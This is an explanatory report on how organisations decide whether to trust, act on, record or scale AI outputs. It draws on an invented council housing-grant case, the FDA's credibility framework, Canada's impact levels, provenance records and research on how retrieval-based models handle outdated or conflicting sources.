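# How organisations decide whether to trust, act on, record or scale AI outputs

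## What organisations decide about an AI output, and what they check

An AI output is anything an artificial intelligence system produces that someone could rely on, such as an answer to a question, a label on a medical scan, a summary of a meeting, a draft letter, a recommendation, or an action like a payment. Councils, hospitals, law firms and companies now receive such outputs in their ordinary work. They must decide whether to believe an output, whether to act on it, whether to keep it as a record of what they did, and whether to let the system behind it produce many more.

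These are separate decisions, though people often call them all "trust". They rest on different evidence, and an organisation can reasonably say yes to one and no to another about the same output.

### How the systems produce their outputs

Most British businesses that use AI use it to work with text. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 private businesses in early 2025. Its *AI Adoption Research* found that 16 per cent of businesses used AI, and 85 per cent of those used it to process or generate language.

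Such tools usually run on a language model. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes answers the same way, a fragment at a time. The answers are often true, but the method does not guarantee it. MBIE's *Use and outputs*, guidance for firms from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, warns that these models can present opinion as fact, skip important details and sometimes fabricate information. Such fabrications are usually called hallucinations.

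A prompt is the question or instruction a user gives the model, together with any attached documents or images. In a product that an organisation buys, the supplier often adds its own standing instructions, which the user may never see.

A model's training data ends at some date and includes few of an organisation's internal documents. Many products therefore use retrieval, in which a search program copies passages from a chosen collection of documents into the prompt before the model answers. The tool can then quote its sources, but its answers also depend on what the collection contains. If the collection holds both an old and a new edition of a rulebook, the search may return either.

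An agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or sending an email, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step. The output may therefore be an action rather than a document that someone can read before acting on it.

The same prompt can produce different answers each time it is used, partly because the software usually chooses among likely words with some randomness. MBIE therefore tells businesses not to count on any specific answer to a specific prompt.

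### An invented example: the housing grant

The example used throughout is invented. A council uses an AI assistant to assess applications for a housing grant. For each application, the assistant returns a label, a reason for it, and quoted passages from the council's guidance. The income limit for the grant rose from £28,000 to £30,000 on 1 April. In May, a person earning £29,200 applies. The assistant quotes the old guidance, with the £28,000 limit, and labels the application "not eligible".

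The answer is wrong because the applicant earns £800 less than the limit now in force. The output quotes genuine council guidance, its arithmetic is correct (£29,200 is more than £28,000), and its reason follows from the quoted passage. But the guidance is out of date, and a caseworker would have to look beyond the output to discover that.

### Four decisions about one output

Trusting an output means believing it for a particular purpose. An output may be good enough to trust for a first draft but not nearly good enough for a refusal letter. This purpose is called the context of use, meaning the specific question the output helps to answer and the part it plays in answering it. MBIE illustrates misplaced trust with a fictional consultancy. A consultant asks an AI tool to summarise recent international research, and the draft contains a striking statistic with a citation to a well-known organisation.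 The consultant reviews it lightly and puts it in a report for a government client. The client tries to follow up the statistic and finds that the cited report does not exist. The consultancy has to review all its sources and loses some of its reputation because it believed the statistic and passed it on, even though nobody made a bad decision based on it.

Acting on an output is a further step, as when the council sends the refusal or the hospital changes the dose. Belief and action usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A junior caseworker may be quite sure that an applicant qualifies but have no power to award the grant. In another of MBIE's examples, an AI system scans transactions for signs of fraud and sends the high-risk ones to an analyst, who makes the final decision. The analyst who opens the file is acting on the flag without yet believing there is fraud.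 This is sensible because checking a file takes little effort and a mistaken accusation can do serious harm.

AI agents make it harder to keep the decision to believe an output separate from the decision to act on it. IT-Online's *CAIOs see where AI creates value, but don’t decide investments* (2026) summarises a survey by IBM, which sells AI, of more than 1,600 chief AI officers and executives in equivalent posts. Of these, 48 per cent said that AI agents initiate and execute actions across their workflows, while 61 per cent said that their organisations had clearly defined who may make decisions about AI and applied those rules consistently. On those figures, a fair number of large AI users have not settled who decides. Where software carries out an output as soon as it appears, an organisation that never separated the two decisions has in effect decided to believe and act on every output.

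Recording an output means keeping it as evidence of what the organisation did or decided, and whether the output is correct has little bearing on whether to keep it. Suppose the council refuses the applicant on the basis of the assistant's answer, and the applicant appeals. The error makes the output more important to keep, because the council needs the wrong label, the reason given for it and the outdated passage to explain the refusal and put it right. If an officer replaced these with a corrected assessment, the file would show a qualified applicant and a refusal with no reason behind it. Many correct outputs don't need to be kept. For example, an officer who asks for a summary of a public web page and only reads it has probably created nothing the council must retain.

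Organisations seem to give less thought to recording AI outputs than to the other decisions. BSI, the British standards body, reported in October 2025 that 32 per cent of business leaders said their organisation had a process for logging problems, concerns or inaccuracies with AI tools. Recording an output also does not show that it is correct. The University of Leeds' *Using AI outputs* makes anyone who re-uses an existing AI output, such as one from an earlier study, responsible for checking it and requires them to cite where it came from. Such re-use will become common, and without a rule like this, a wrong answer that was properly filed could later be treated as an established fact.

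A decision to scale is about the whole system. The council might extend the assistant from one team to every application, or stop having a caseworker read each result. Correct outputs can hide a fault that matters to this decision. For an applicant who earns £35,000, the assistant consults the same superseded guidance and returns "not eligible", which is right because £35,000 exceeds both the old and new limits. It also gets the income test right for somebody who earns £25,000. The fault affects only people who earn more than £28,000 and no more than £30,000. If four in every hundred applicants fall in that band and the assistant makes no other mistakes, a manager who tested it on a typical hundred would find 96 correct answers and might well call that good enough. The system would then turn away every household that the new limit had just brought into the scheme.

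MBIE also gives a fictional example of scaling, in which a skincare retailer adds AI tools to its online shop to grow quickly. The tools write product descriptions and customer reviews and publish them automatically. Some descriptions claim all-natural ingredients for products that contain others, and the reviews appear under fake customer profiles. Automatic publication left no editor to catch false descriptions in draft, and the retailer learned of the errors from customers who phoned. It then turned off automatic publication and had people review every AI-written description before publishing it.

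An organisation may also scale a system when it has little reason to believe the individual outputs. A bad film recommendation wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time, and MBIE accepts that a tool for suggesting films or products might not need anyone to check its outputs.

### One output and the system behind it

As the hundred applications show, checking whether one answer is right takes different work from checking whether the system is good enough. A caseworker can check an answer by reading the guidance, looking at its date and comparing it with the applicant's income. The council needs many cases with known answers, including rare and awkward ones, to judge the system. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* separates these tasks in its guidance for public services, under which staff should understand what a system does and where its limits lie, and also check that its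 outputs are reliable, accurate enough for the purpose and appropriate for the people affected.

A system's track record affects how closely someone needs to check its next output. MBIE bases the level of human review on the system's proven reliability and on how much inaccuracy the business can tolerate. This is a reasonable way to allocate staff time, but it does not settle an individual case. The 96 correct answers don't help the applicant on £29,200, because the assistant is wrong for everyone in that income band. An average over all applicants hides this, and the council would need to know which applicants to group together before it could use the success rate to judge this applicant's answer.

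Drawing conclusions about the system from a single case is also risky, and what the council can conclude depends on the cause of the error. If the assistant had misread a smudged payslip, the council would correct one assessment and perhaps do nothing more. But an outdated document in the collection makes every application since 1 April from somebody in the affected band suspect, and the council ought to find and review those applications. Replacing the guidance will improve the assistant's later answers, but it will not reverse the refusals the assistant has already contributed to.

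### The five checks

Five checks supply much of the evidence for these decisions, each on a different question. The table states each question in general form, then as the council would have to ask it.

| Check | The question it answers | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where did the inputs come from, in which version, and what has happened to them since? | Which edition of the guidance did the assistant use? |
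| Evidence support | Does the cited passage, read in context, establish the claim attached to it? | Does a passage about a £28,000 limit show that this applicant fails in May? |
| Authority to act | Who has the power, by law or delegation, to approve the output or carry it out? | Which officer may refuse a grant? |
| Official status | Does the output stand as the organisation's own decision, statement or record? | Is "not eligible" a suggestion to a caseworker or the council's decision? |
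| Consistency | Do repeated runs on the same request give the same result? | Would ten runs all return "not eligible"? |

Checking provenance catches the council's error most directly, because anyone who asks for the edition will see that it predates April. A check of evidence support catches it only if the checker reads enough context to tell whether the quoted sentence still applies, rather than just comparing the sentence with the label. The output could pass all the remaining checks. An officer with full power to refuse grants might sign the refusal, the council might issue it as its formal decision, and ten runs might all return the same wrong label. Having an officer read the output first may not catch the error either, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong.

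So an organisation cannot add up the checks an output passes and treat the total as a measure of how trustworthy it is. Consistency is evidence that the system is stable, but very weak evidence that an answer is true. Authority and official status have no bearing on truth, but they matter because a correct answer can still cause problems without them. If a trainee with no delegated power sends out a letter awarding the grant, the applicant may hold a promise that the council never validly made, even though the applicant qualifies.

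### How much checking goes on

A recent survey suggests that many managers check AI outputs irregularly and that some have acted on wrong ones. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reported in November 2026 on a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a consumer research company. Of these leaders, 56 per cent had at some point based a major decision on an AI output that proved wrong or misleading. Only 29 per cent said that they verify AI outputs "most of the time", 31 per cent check occasionally, and 36 per cent cross-check with a different AI tool. Two-thirds had unknowingly acted on out-of-date data or insights, as the council did. When asked who is responsible if an AI-informed decision goes wrong, 34 per cent said that responsibility is shared, 23 per cent named the organisation, 22 per cent the AI provider and 20 per cent the employee who used the output.

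ITPro does not state how many leaders GWI questioned, when, or how it chose them, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The article also describes the share who reported financial losses as "more than half" but gives the figure as 26 per cent. The 56 per cent is the share of leaders with at least one bad decision at any time, so it does not show how often AI outputs are wrong.

GWI also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells survey data about consumers, and its *About us* page presents that data as what makes AI "real, human, and trustworthy". *The AI trust problem*, a GWI marketing article, compares adding the company's data to an AI product to switching on a setting called "trustworthy". A finding that executives rely on stale and untraceable information could help GWI sell fresh information. The finding may still be true, but this interest is a reason to see the method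 before relying on the exact percentages.

The official figures are more reassuring. Among the AI-using businesses in DSIT's survey, 84 per cent reported at least some human input or checking of what the AI produced, 67 per cent reported significant input or checking, and 2 per cent reported none. DSIT's evidence is stronger because it published its method and weighted its sample by size and sector. But it asked different people a different question, more than a year earlier. Its interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology in each business, and that person may know the intended procedure better than what colleagues actually do. DSIT cautions that this approach gives no insight into "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge. Both results could be true if most firms have some human checking but many of their managers skip it on a given day. Both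 also rely on self-reports, and neither shows whether the checking was any good.

That last gap matters most for the 36 per cent who check one AI tool with another. Whether this helps depends on what information the second tool uses. If the council ran the £29,200 application through a second assistant that searched the same documents, it could easily retrieve the same superseded guidance and return the same label, and the caseworker would be more confident in a wrong answer. A second assistant with access only to the current guidance would apply the £30,000 limit and return a different label, giving staff a reason to check the dates.

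## Setting how much proof an output needs

Checking takes staff time, so no organisation can run every check in full on every output. It should decide which outputs get the most scrutiny before it sees them. The council's wrong answer about the applicant on £29,200 included a genuine quotation and correct arithmetic, so a caseworker who read it before deciding how closely to check it would probably have only glanced at it. Similarly, an organisation that sees test results before setting a standard may be tempted to choose whatever standard the system happened to meet.

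An organisation can know what it will use an output for, and how much damage a wrong decision would do, before the output arrives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has a procedure based on those two facts.

### The FDA's seven steps

The procedure appears in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance does not cover AI used to discover drugs or AI that only speeds up office work, such as drafting a submission. The procedure is meant to establish credibility, which the FDA defines as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, backed by evidence collected for that purpose.

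The document was still a draft in June 2026, according to the FDA drug centre's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Henderson, in the trade article *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, also describes it as a draft, more than a year after comments closed in April 2025. Even a final version would be a recommendation that companies could depart from, and it may take a while. The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports uncertainty about how fast the agency's AI plans will now move.

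The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an invented medicine, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The results showed that some participants had a low risk of the reaction, and the company wants to send such low-risk people home instead.

Step 1 is to state the question of interest, the specific question or decision that the model addresses. Here, the question is which participants are at low enough risk to go without hospital monitoring.

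Step 2 is to define the context of use: what the model does, how the company will use its output, and what other evidence will help answer the question. For Drug A, the model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory values and characteristics recorded at the start. The company proposes to use that prediction alone to decide who goes home.

Step 3 is to assess model risk, the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The FDA combines two ratings to assess it. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, based on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to follow. Drug A's model has high influence because no other evidence bears on the decision. The decision consequence is also high because a participant could have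 the reaction at home, far from treatment, so the model risk is high.

A second invented case shows why the two ratings need to be separate. Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the model risk as medium. The sampling doesn't change the decision consequence, because the FDA rates consequence regardless of how anyone uses the model.

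How much such a backstop should lower the rating depends on which errors it can catch. Suppose one vial in a thousand is badly filled and the manufacturer measures 20 vials from each batch. The sample has only about a 2 per cent chance of including a bad vial. Sampling would expose a machine that underfills the whole batch, but the manufacturer still depends almost entirely on the AI to catch scattered faults. The FDA's example does not distinguish between these two kinds of error, and "low influence" seems too low a rating for scattered faults.

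Step 4 is to write a plan for testing the model, with more demanding tests and fuller documentation where the risk is higher. The plan describes the model, the data that shaped it, and how the company will evaluate it on data it did not use in development. Every performance figure should come with a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA's worked examples stop at step 3, but a plan for Drug A would fairly clearly have to measure how many of the participants who go on to have the reaction were labelled low risk by the model. Overall accuracy would hide this, because if two participants in a hundred have the reaction, a model that labels everyone low risk is still 98 per cent accurate.

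In step 5 the company carries out the plan. In step 6 it reports the results and any departures from the plan, so that a reader can see whether it relaxed a test. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency early, which makes it harder to adjust either to suit the results.

In Step 7, the company decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the evidence falls short, the company can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the proposed use. For Drug A, the company might have a doctor assess each low-risk participant independently before discharge. It would then have to rate the new arrangement, because the context of use has changed.

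The same reasoning applies to the housing grant, where a wrong refusal has the same consequence whether the assistant's label goes straight into a letter or to a caseworker first. The label's influence falls only if the caseworker also uses other evidence, such as the current guidance. A caseworker who reads only the passage the assistant quotes adds hardly any evidence, so the council should still rate the label's influence as high.

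The FDA's medical device centre is considering a related scheme for devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two scales, one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output and one for what the device does, from giving information to taking action by itself. The second scale suits AI agents better than a measure of evidence does, because an agent may act before anyone has compared its output with anything else. The FDA's discussion paper was published in August 2026 and is not even draft guidance.

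### Canada's impact levels

The FDA leaves each company to work out, with the agency's advice, what a high rating should require, while Canada's federal government attaches set duties to each rating. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as amended in June 2025, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before a department uses such a system, it fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data, the decision and the people it affects. The answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to a level.

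| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Main duties at this level |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Publish the assessment and give a general explanation of decisions |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Also have qualified experts review the system, and publish the review or a summary |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Also have a person make the final decision, and get approval from the head of the department |
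| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | As at Level III, but with approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issues the directive |

The effects that count include those on people's rights, health, dignity and economic interests. For a housing grant, the important boundary would be between Levels II and III, because below it the system may refuse an applicant without a person taking part. An applicant who loses a tenancy while waiting for an appeal may not get it back. That is a good reason to choose Level III, even though the council could argue that the right to appeal makes a refusal reversible.

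Fixed duties are easier to predict and audit than a plan negotiated case by case, but much depends on the scoring. The questionnaire also gives points for safeguards such as consultation and data-quality measures. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points gets a 15 per cent reduction in its impact score. That reduction would move a system that scored 55 per cent from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision, although a wrong decision would do the same harm as before. The FDA instead lets safeguards lower the model's influence but not the decision consequence.

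### When review pays for itself

Neither scheme determines whether a particular routine check is worth its cost. An organisation can judge this by comparing that cost with the losses the check is likely to prevent. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss from an uncorrected error, d the share of errors that review catches, and c the cost of reviewing one output.

Without review, the average loss per output is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its average cost is c + (1 − d) × p × L. The second figure is lower than the first when

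d × p × L > c.

Suppose that 4 per cent of outputs are wrong, an uncorrected error costs £500, a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and each review costs £8. Review then prevents an average loss of £14 per output (d × p × L = 0.7 × 0.04 × £500), which is more than it costs. Over 1,000 outputs, the organisation would spend £8,000 on review and catch 28 of the 40 errors, preventing £14,000 of losses. If the system improves and the error rate falls to 2 per cent, review prevents an average loss of only £7 per output and no longer pays. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × L), which here is £8 ÷ (0.7 × £500), or about 2.3 per cent.

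The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct answer. If they wrongly overturned 2 per cent of the correct outputs in the first example, at a cost of £500 each, they would add an average loss of £9.60 per output, and review would no longer save money. Organisations also need to measure d, since automation bias may leave it far below 70 per cent.

### Where the cost rule breaks down

Organisations often lack the error rate they need to apply the rule. The FDA notes that uncertainty about the accuracy of a model in use can be hard to quantify. A small trial may not show whether the rate is below break-even. If staff check 100 randomly chosen outputs and find two errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, which includes the break-even rate of 2.3 per cent. Staff would have to check about 130 outputs and find no errors to be 95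 per cent confident that the rate was below break-even. That result would go out of date if the guidance, the model or the mix of applicants changed.

Errors may also cluster in one group. In the housing example, they all affect applicants whose income falls between the old and new limits. If four applicants in every hundred are in that band, the average error rate is 4 per cent, so under the rule the council would review everyone, at a cost of £800 per hundred applications. Reviewing only the four in the band would cost £32 and catch the same errors. If only two in every hundred were in the band, the average would fall to 2 per cent and the council would review nobody, even though the assistant was wrong about every person in the band. The FDA warns of a similar pattern in medicine, where a model may perform worse for populations that its training data under-represents. Clustering can also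 make d unreliable, because a reviewer who works from the same superseded guidance as the assistant will miss all of these errors, however many other errors they catch.

A more basic objection is that setting L for Drug A would mean putting a price on a trial participant's death and comparing it with the cost of a hospital bed. Such comparisons can be legitimate. Health services weigh money against health when they choose which treatments to fund, but they do so openly and for a whole population. The cost rule can also hide the fact that the council saves £8 by skipping a review while a wrongly refused applicant bears most of the loss. A council that counted only its own losses could set L close to zero and never review anything. Even if the council set L honestly, saving staff time would be a poor justification for wrongly refusing somebody with a legal right to the grant.

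A defender of the cost rule can reply that it was always meant to be used with other requirements. Hard limits, which no calculation can override, come first. Tiers such as Canada's levels then set the minimum checks for each kind of use, and organisations use the cost rule only to decide whether to add more. This deals fairly well with harms to rights and health, because a department with a Level III system must have a person make the final decision even if its estimate of p is tiny. It also helps when error rates are unknown, since an organisation can often tell that a mistake would be serious long before it can tell how common mistakes are.

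Clustered errors are harder to handle with tiers, because a tier applies to a whole use. The council's assistant would be in the same tier whether its errors were scattered or all fell on one income band. The council would need a further limit for cases where errors are likely to cluster, such as a rule that someone checks every application within £2,000 of the income threshold against the current guidance. That rule would have caught the error for the applicant on £29,200, but only if someone had guessed in advance that cases near the threshold were risky. To find faults that nobody had guessed, the council would also have to review a random sample of outputs, even where the cost rule would not justify a review.

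## Checking where the inputs came from and which source prevails

Requiring someone to check borderline applications against the current guidance works only if they can tell which guidance is current. The assistant's answer about the applicant on £29,200 does not help, because the sentence it quotes has no edition, date or sign that a newer edition exists.

The council can use the output's provenance (the documented history of its inputs) to find out which document the assistant used. It must then decide whether that document should have prevailed over the others in the collection, which requires an agreed order of precedence among sources.

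### How a passage loses its date

Suppose the old guidance, edition 6, is a 40-page PDF. Its cover names the council's housing policy team as the issuer and gives the date the edition came into force. The edition number is in the footer of every page. Software has to prepare the file before the assistant can search it, and each step can lose information.

Software that extracts text from a file often discards headers and footers as clutter, including the edition number. It can also flatten a table of income limits into a string of figures, so "£28,000" no longer appears beside "single applicant".

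Splitting cuts the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because short passages are easier to search and take up less of the prompt. This may separate a passage that begins "Household income must not exceed £28,000" from its chapter heading, "Properties inside the city boundary", and from the next paragraph, which exempts disabled applicants. The cover page becomes a separate passage, which a search about income is unlikely to return.

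Retrieval then picks passages for the prompt. Many search tools convert each passage and each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This method can barely distinguish two editions of a rule. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", with both versions about equally similar to the question. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a question about the status of one function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool. Ordinary retrieval also returns near-identical passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and version 16.20.2 lists the function as deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it.

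A tool that searches the web may use even less of the source. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had changed since their training. The models often answered from the short extracts on the results page without opening the pages. Those answers were more often out of date and more often misrepresented what they cited. This is a correlation, so relying on extracts may not be the whole cause.

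Finally, the software pastes the passages into the prompt, sometimes with no label beyond "Document 1", and the model writes its answer. The caseworker sees one sentence out of 40 pages. Staff can prevent most of these losses by entering the issuer, edition, area and dates when they load a document, and having the software attach these details to every passage. The end date would still be missing from Edition 6, because its writers did not know when a new edition would replace it.

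### A provenance record for the refusal

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model for recording provenance using three types of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

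Each edition of the council's housing guidance needs its own entry, because an entity must have "fixed aspects" and the guidance's contents change. A record of the wrong refusal might look like this, with W3C's names for the relations in the middle column.

| Item | Relation | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, edition 6 | WasAttributedTo | Housing policy team |
| Guidance, edition 7 | WasDerivedFrom (as a revision) | Guidance, edition 6 |
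| Extraction and splitting | Used | Guidance, edition 6 |
| Passage 14 | WasGeneratedBy | Extraction and splitting |
| Passage 14 | WasDerivedFrom | Guidance, edition 6 |
| Assessment run, 12 May | Used | Passage 14 |
| Assessment run, 12 May | Used | The application |
| Label "not eligible" | WasGeneratedBy | Assessment run, 12 May |
| Assessment run, 12 May | WasAssociatedWith | The assistant |
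| The assistant | ActedOnBehalfOf | Housing grants team |

An officer can follow the links from the label to the run, from the run to passage 14, and from there to edition 6, which edition 7 revises. A program could follow the same links to list every run since 1 April that used passage 14, giving the council the other applications it needs to review. This works only if the entry for edition 7 includes the date it took effect, since the council may well have published it some weeks earlier.

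The table does not list the label as derived from passage 14. W3C warns that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a log can show that a passage was in the prompt without showing that it affected the answer. The council could test whether it did by running the assessment several times with the passage and several times without it. If the label changes when the passage is missing, the passage very probably influenced it.

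The grants team is partly responsible for the result even when the assistant is listed as an agent, because W3C's definition of delegation leaves some responsibility with whoever an agent acts for.

### What to keep so that someone can reconstruct an output

PROV provides a structure, but each organisation chooses the details. To explain the refusal a year later, the council would need roughly these fields.

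| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Run number and exact time | Placing the run before or after a change in the rules |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Seeing everything the model received, not just the caseworker's question |
| The search query and every passage it returned | Finding out whether the current guidance was available |
| Issuer, edition, area, dates in force and position in the document, for each passage | Deciding which passage should have prevailed |
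| A stored copy of each source document | Reading the surrounding text after the original has changed |
| The configuration, such as model version and settings | Ruling other causes in or out, since these can also change an answer |
| The output exactly as the system returned it | Separating the system's error from later edits |
| Who reviewed the output, when, and what they changed | Finding out whether a person had the chance to catch the error |

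Some suppliers will not disclose their standing instructions. In that case, the council can record the product version and date, and ask for a contract term that requires the supplier to keep the instructions and produce them in a dispute. The stored prompts will also contain applicants' incomes and addresses, so the council should restrict who can read them. Records law determines how long the council must keep the prompts.

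A web link is a poor substitute for a stored copy. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tried to archive 87 official medical web pages automatically for *Stale-Document Poisoning* and captured 39. The other 48 blocked the software or were unavailable.

Yamakawa (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, proposes a stricter kind of log. The paper is one person's working draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards and due to expire in August 2026, so it has no official standing. Two of its ideas are still useful. First, each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so if anyone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Second, every attempt in the log must have exactly one outcome, so deleting an embarrassing answer leaves a visible gap. The second rule would not expose runs that nobody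 logged, but the council could look for those by comparing the number of logged runs with the number of applications it received.

### Hashes, signatures and content credentials

The fingerprint in such a log is a content hash, a short string that a program calculates from the exact contents of a file. Changing a single character changes the string, and with a standard method such as SHA-256 nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same string. If the council stored a hash of edition 6 in May, it can show next year that the copy in its archive is the same file, provided nobody could have tampered with the stored hash. The hash does not show who wrote the file or whether its contents are right. A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because saving the same words in a new format also changes the hash.

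A digital signature also ties the contents to a signer. The signer produces the signature with a secret key, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and a certificate links that public key to a name. A valid signature shows that somebody who controlled the secret key signed exactly these contents. It does not show that the contents are true, since an employer can sign a payslip with the wrong salary on it. The council's signature on edition 6 would also still be valid in May, because it confirms what the council issued, not whether the rule still applies.

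Content credentials extend this to a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops them for images, video, audio and documents. A credential is a set of statements about the file, such as when a device created it, what edits followed and whether an AI system took part. The software or device that did the work signs the statements and ties them to the file with a hash. C2PA (2025) says it preferred established technology, such as X.509 certificates, to make adoption easier. Credentials therefore have the same limits as other signatures. A valid credential shows that the file and its stated history have not changed since signing, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA says it cannot show whether the content is true or accurate.

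Suppose an applicant photographs a payslip with a phone that adds credentials. The council can check that nobody has edited the photograph since the phone signed it. But the credentials would be equally valid if the applicant had photographed a printed forgery, because that photograph would also be unedited.

Most files have no credentials, and their absence is not evidence of forgery. Adding credentials is optional, anyone can remove them, and a program that does not support them may crop an image without updating its history. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe", and it says it does not want such files to be universally less trusted. If the council rejected every payslip photograph without credentials, it would turn away honest applicants whose phones had never added any.

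### Which source prevails

None of these tools would have helped the applicant on £29,200, because edition 6 was authentic. The council needed a rule that ranked edition 6 below another source. Source authority determines whether a source prevails when sources conflict. Suppose national regulations set the income limit and the council's guidance explains those regulations to caseworkers.

Law prevails over guidance. If the government raises the limit but the council's latest guidance still gives the old one, caseworkers must apply the new limit.

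A current rule prevails over a superseded one, but "current" means in force for the case being decided, and that is not always the newest rule. Suppose someone with an income of £29,200 applied on 28 March and the council decides the case in May. If the regulations tie the limit to the date of application, the old £28,000 limit applies and the applicant does not qualify. A system that always used the newest document would wrongly award the grant.

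The body that issued a rule prevails over anyone who summarises it. For example, the text of the regulations outranks a charity's leaflet, the council's own FAQ and an AI-written summary, even if they are clear and recent.

These rules can conflict. A caseworker who looked only at dates would follow last week's leaflet over regulations from March. The council therefore has to apply the rules in order. It should first set aside any source that does not cover the place and date in question, then put law above guidance and originals above summaries, and use dates only to choose between versions of the same document. Which source prevails also depends on the question. The regulations set the limit but don't record what this applicant earns, so a payslip is the better source for that.

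### Grading a source and its information separately

No legal ranking of sources can settle whether an applicant has an undeclared second job. Intelligence services routinely face such questions, and many grade each report twice, a method that dates back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. Dragos, in a post on a working group's forum, reproduces NATO's January 2003 definitions of the grades, which NATO updated in 2016.

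Each report gets a letter for its source's record and a number for the information itself. The letters run from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F for a source that nobody has used before. In the 2003 version, 1 means confirmed by another source, 2 probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable, with 6 for information that nobody can yet compare with anything. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is graded B2.

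NATO requires its analysts to grade a source's reliability separately from a report's credibility, because reliable sources can be wrong and unreliable ones right. A single score might give "medium" both to a trusted informant's report that contradicts everything else (A5) and to a discredited source's report that other evidence has confirmed (E1). Yet an analyst could use the E1 report, and would want to know what had gone wrong with the A5 report. Separate grades also make it harder for analysts to substitute a source's reputation for evidence about the report. Analysts find the instruction difficult to follow and tend to give matching grades such as A1 and B2.

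If a neighbour writes to report the second job and has never contacted the council before, the report is graded F6. This means only that nobody can yet judge the source or the claim, so it is not a low grade. If the employer's payroll records then confirm the job, the report becomes an F1. In Edition 6, by contrast, the housing policy team might deserve an A as a source, but the claim that the limit is £28,000 in May contradicts the regulations and deserves a 5.

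The 2003 definition of grade 1 requires certainty that the confirmation comes from a different source. Three web pages that copy one press release count as one source, and language models are bad at recognising when sources are not independent in this way.

### What models do when documents conflict

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models favour some types of source over others. They gave 13 models pairs of tables about an invented person, building or event. The paired tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. The researchers compared each model's answers with and without the source names. They used 7,440 pairs and showed each in both orders. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government came first in the combined ranking.

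That preference reversed when the weaker source's table appeared twice. All 13 models then favoured the social media user over the government agency, although the second table was an exact copy from the same user. On average, the repetition shifted the preference by about 30 percentage points. When a single table carried the names of two different users, the shift was only about 6 points, so the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of users named as its source. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

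This is a problem for the council, because the old limit has probably been copied into training slides, a web page and a standard letter. A search could return three passages with £28,000 and one with £30,000. However, the experiment used older models that anyone can download, and they had to pick an answer without reasoning first. It also compared types of source, not legal standing, so it doesn't show whether a model would put regulations above guidance.

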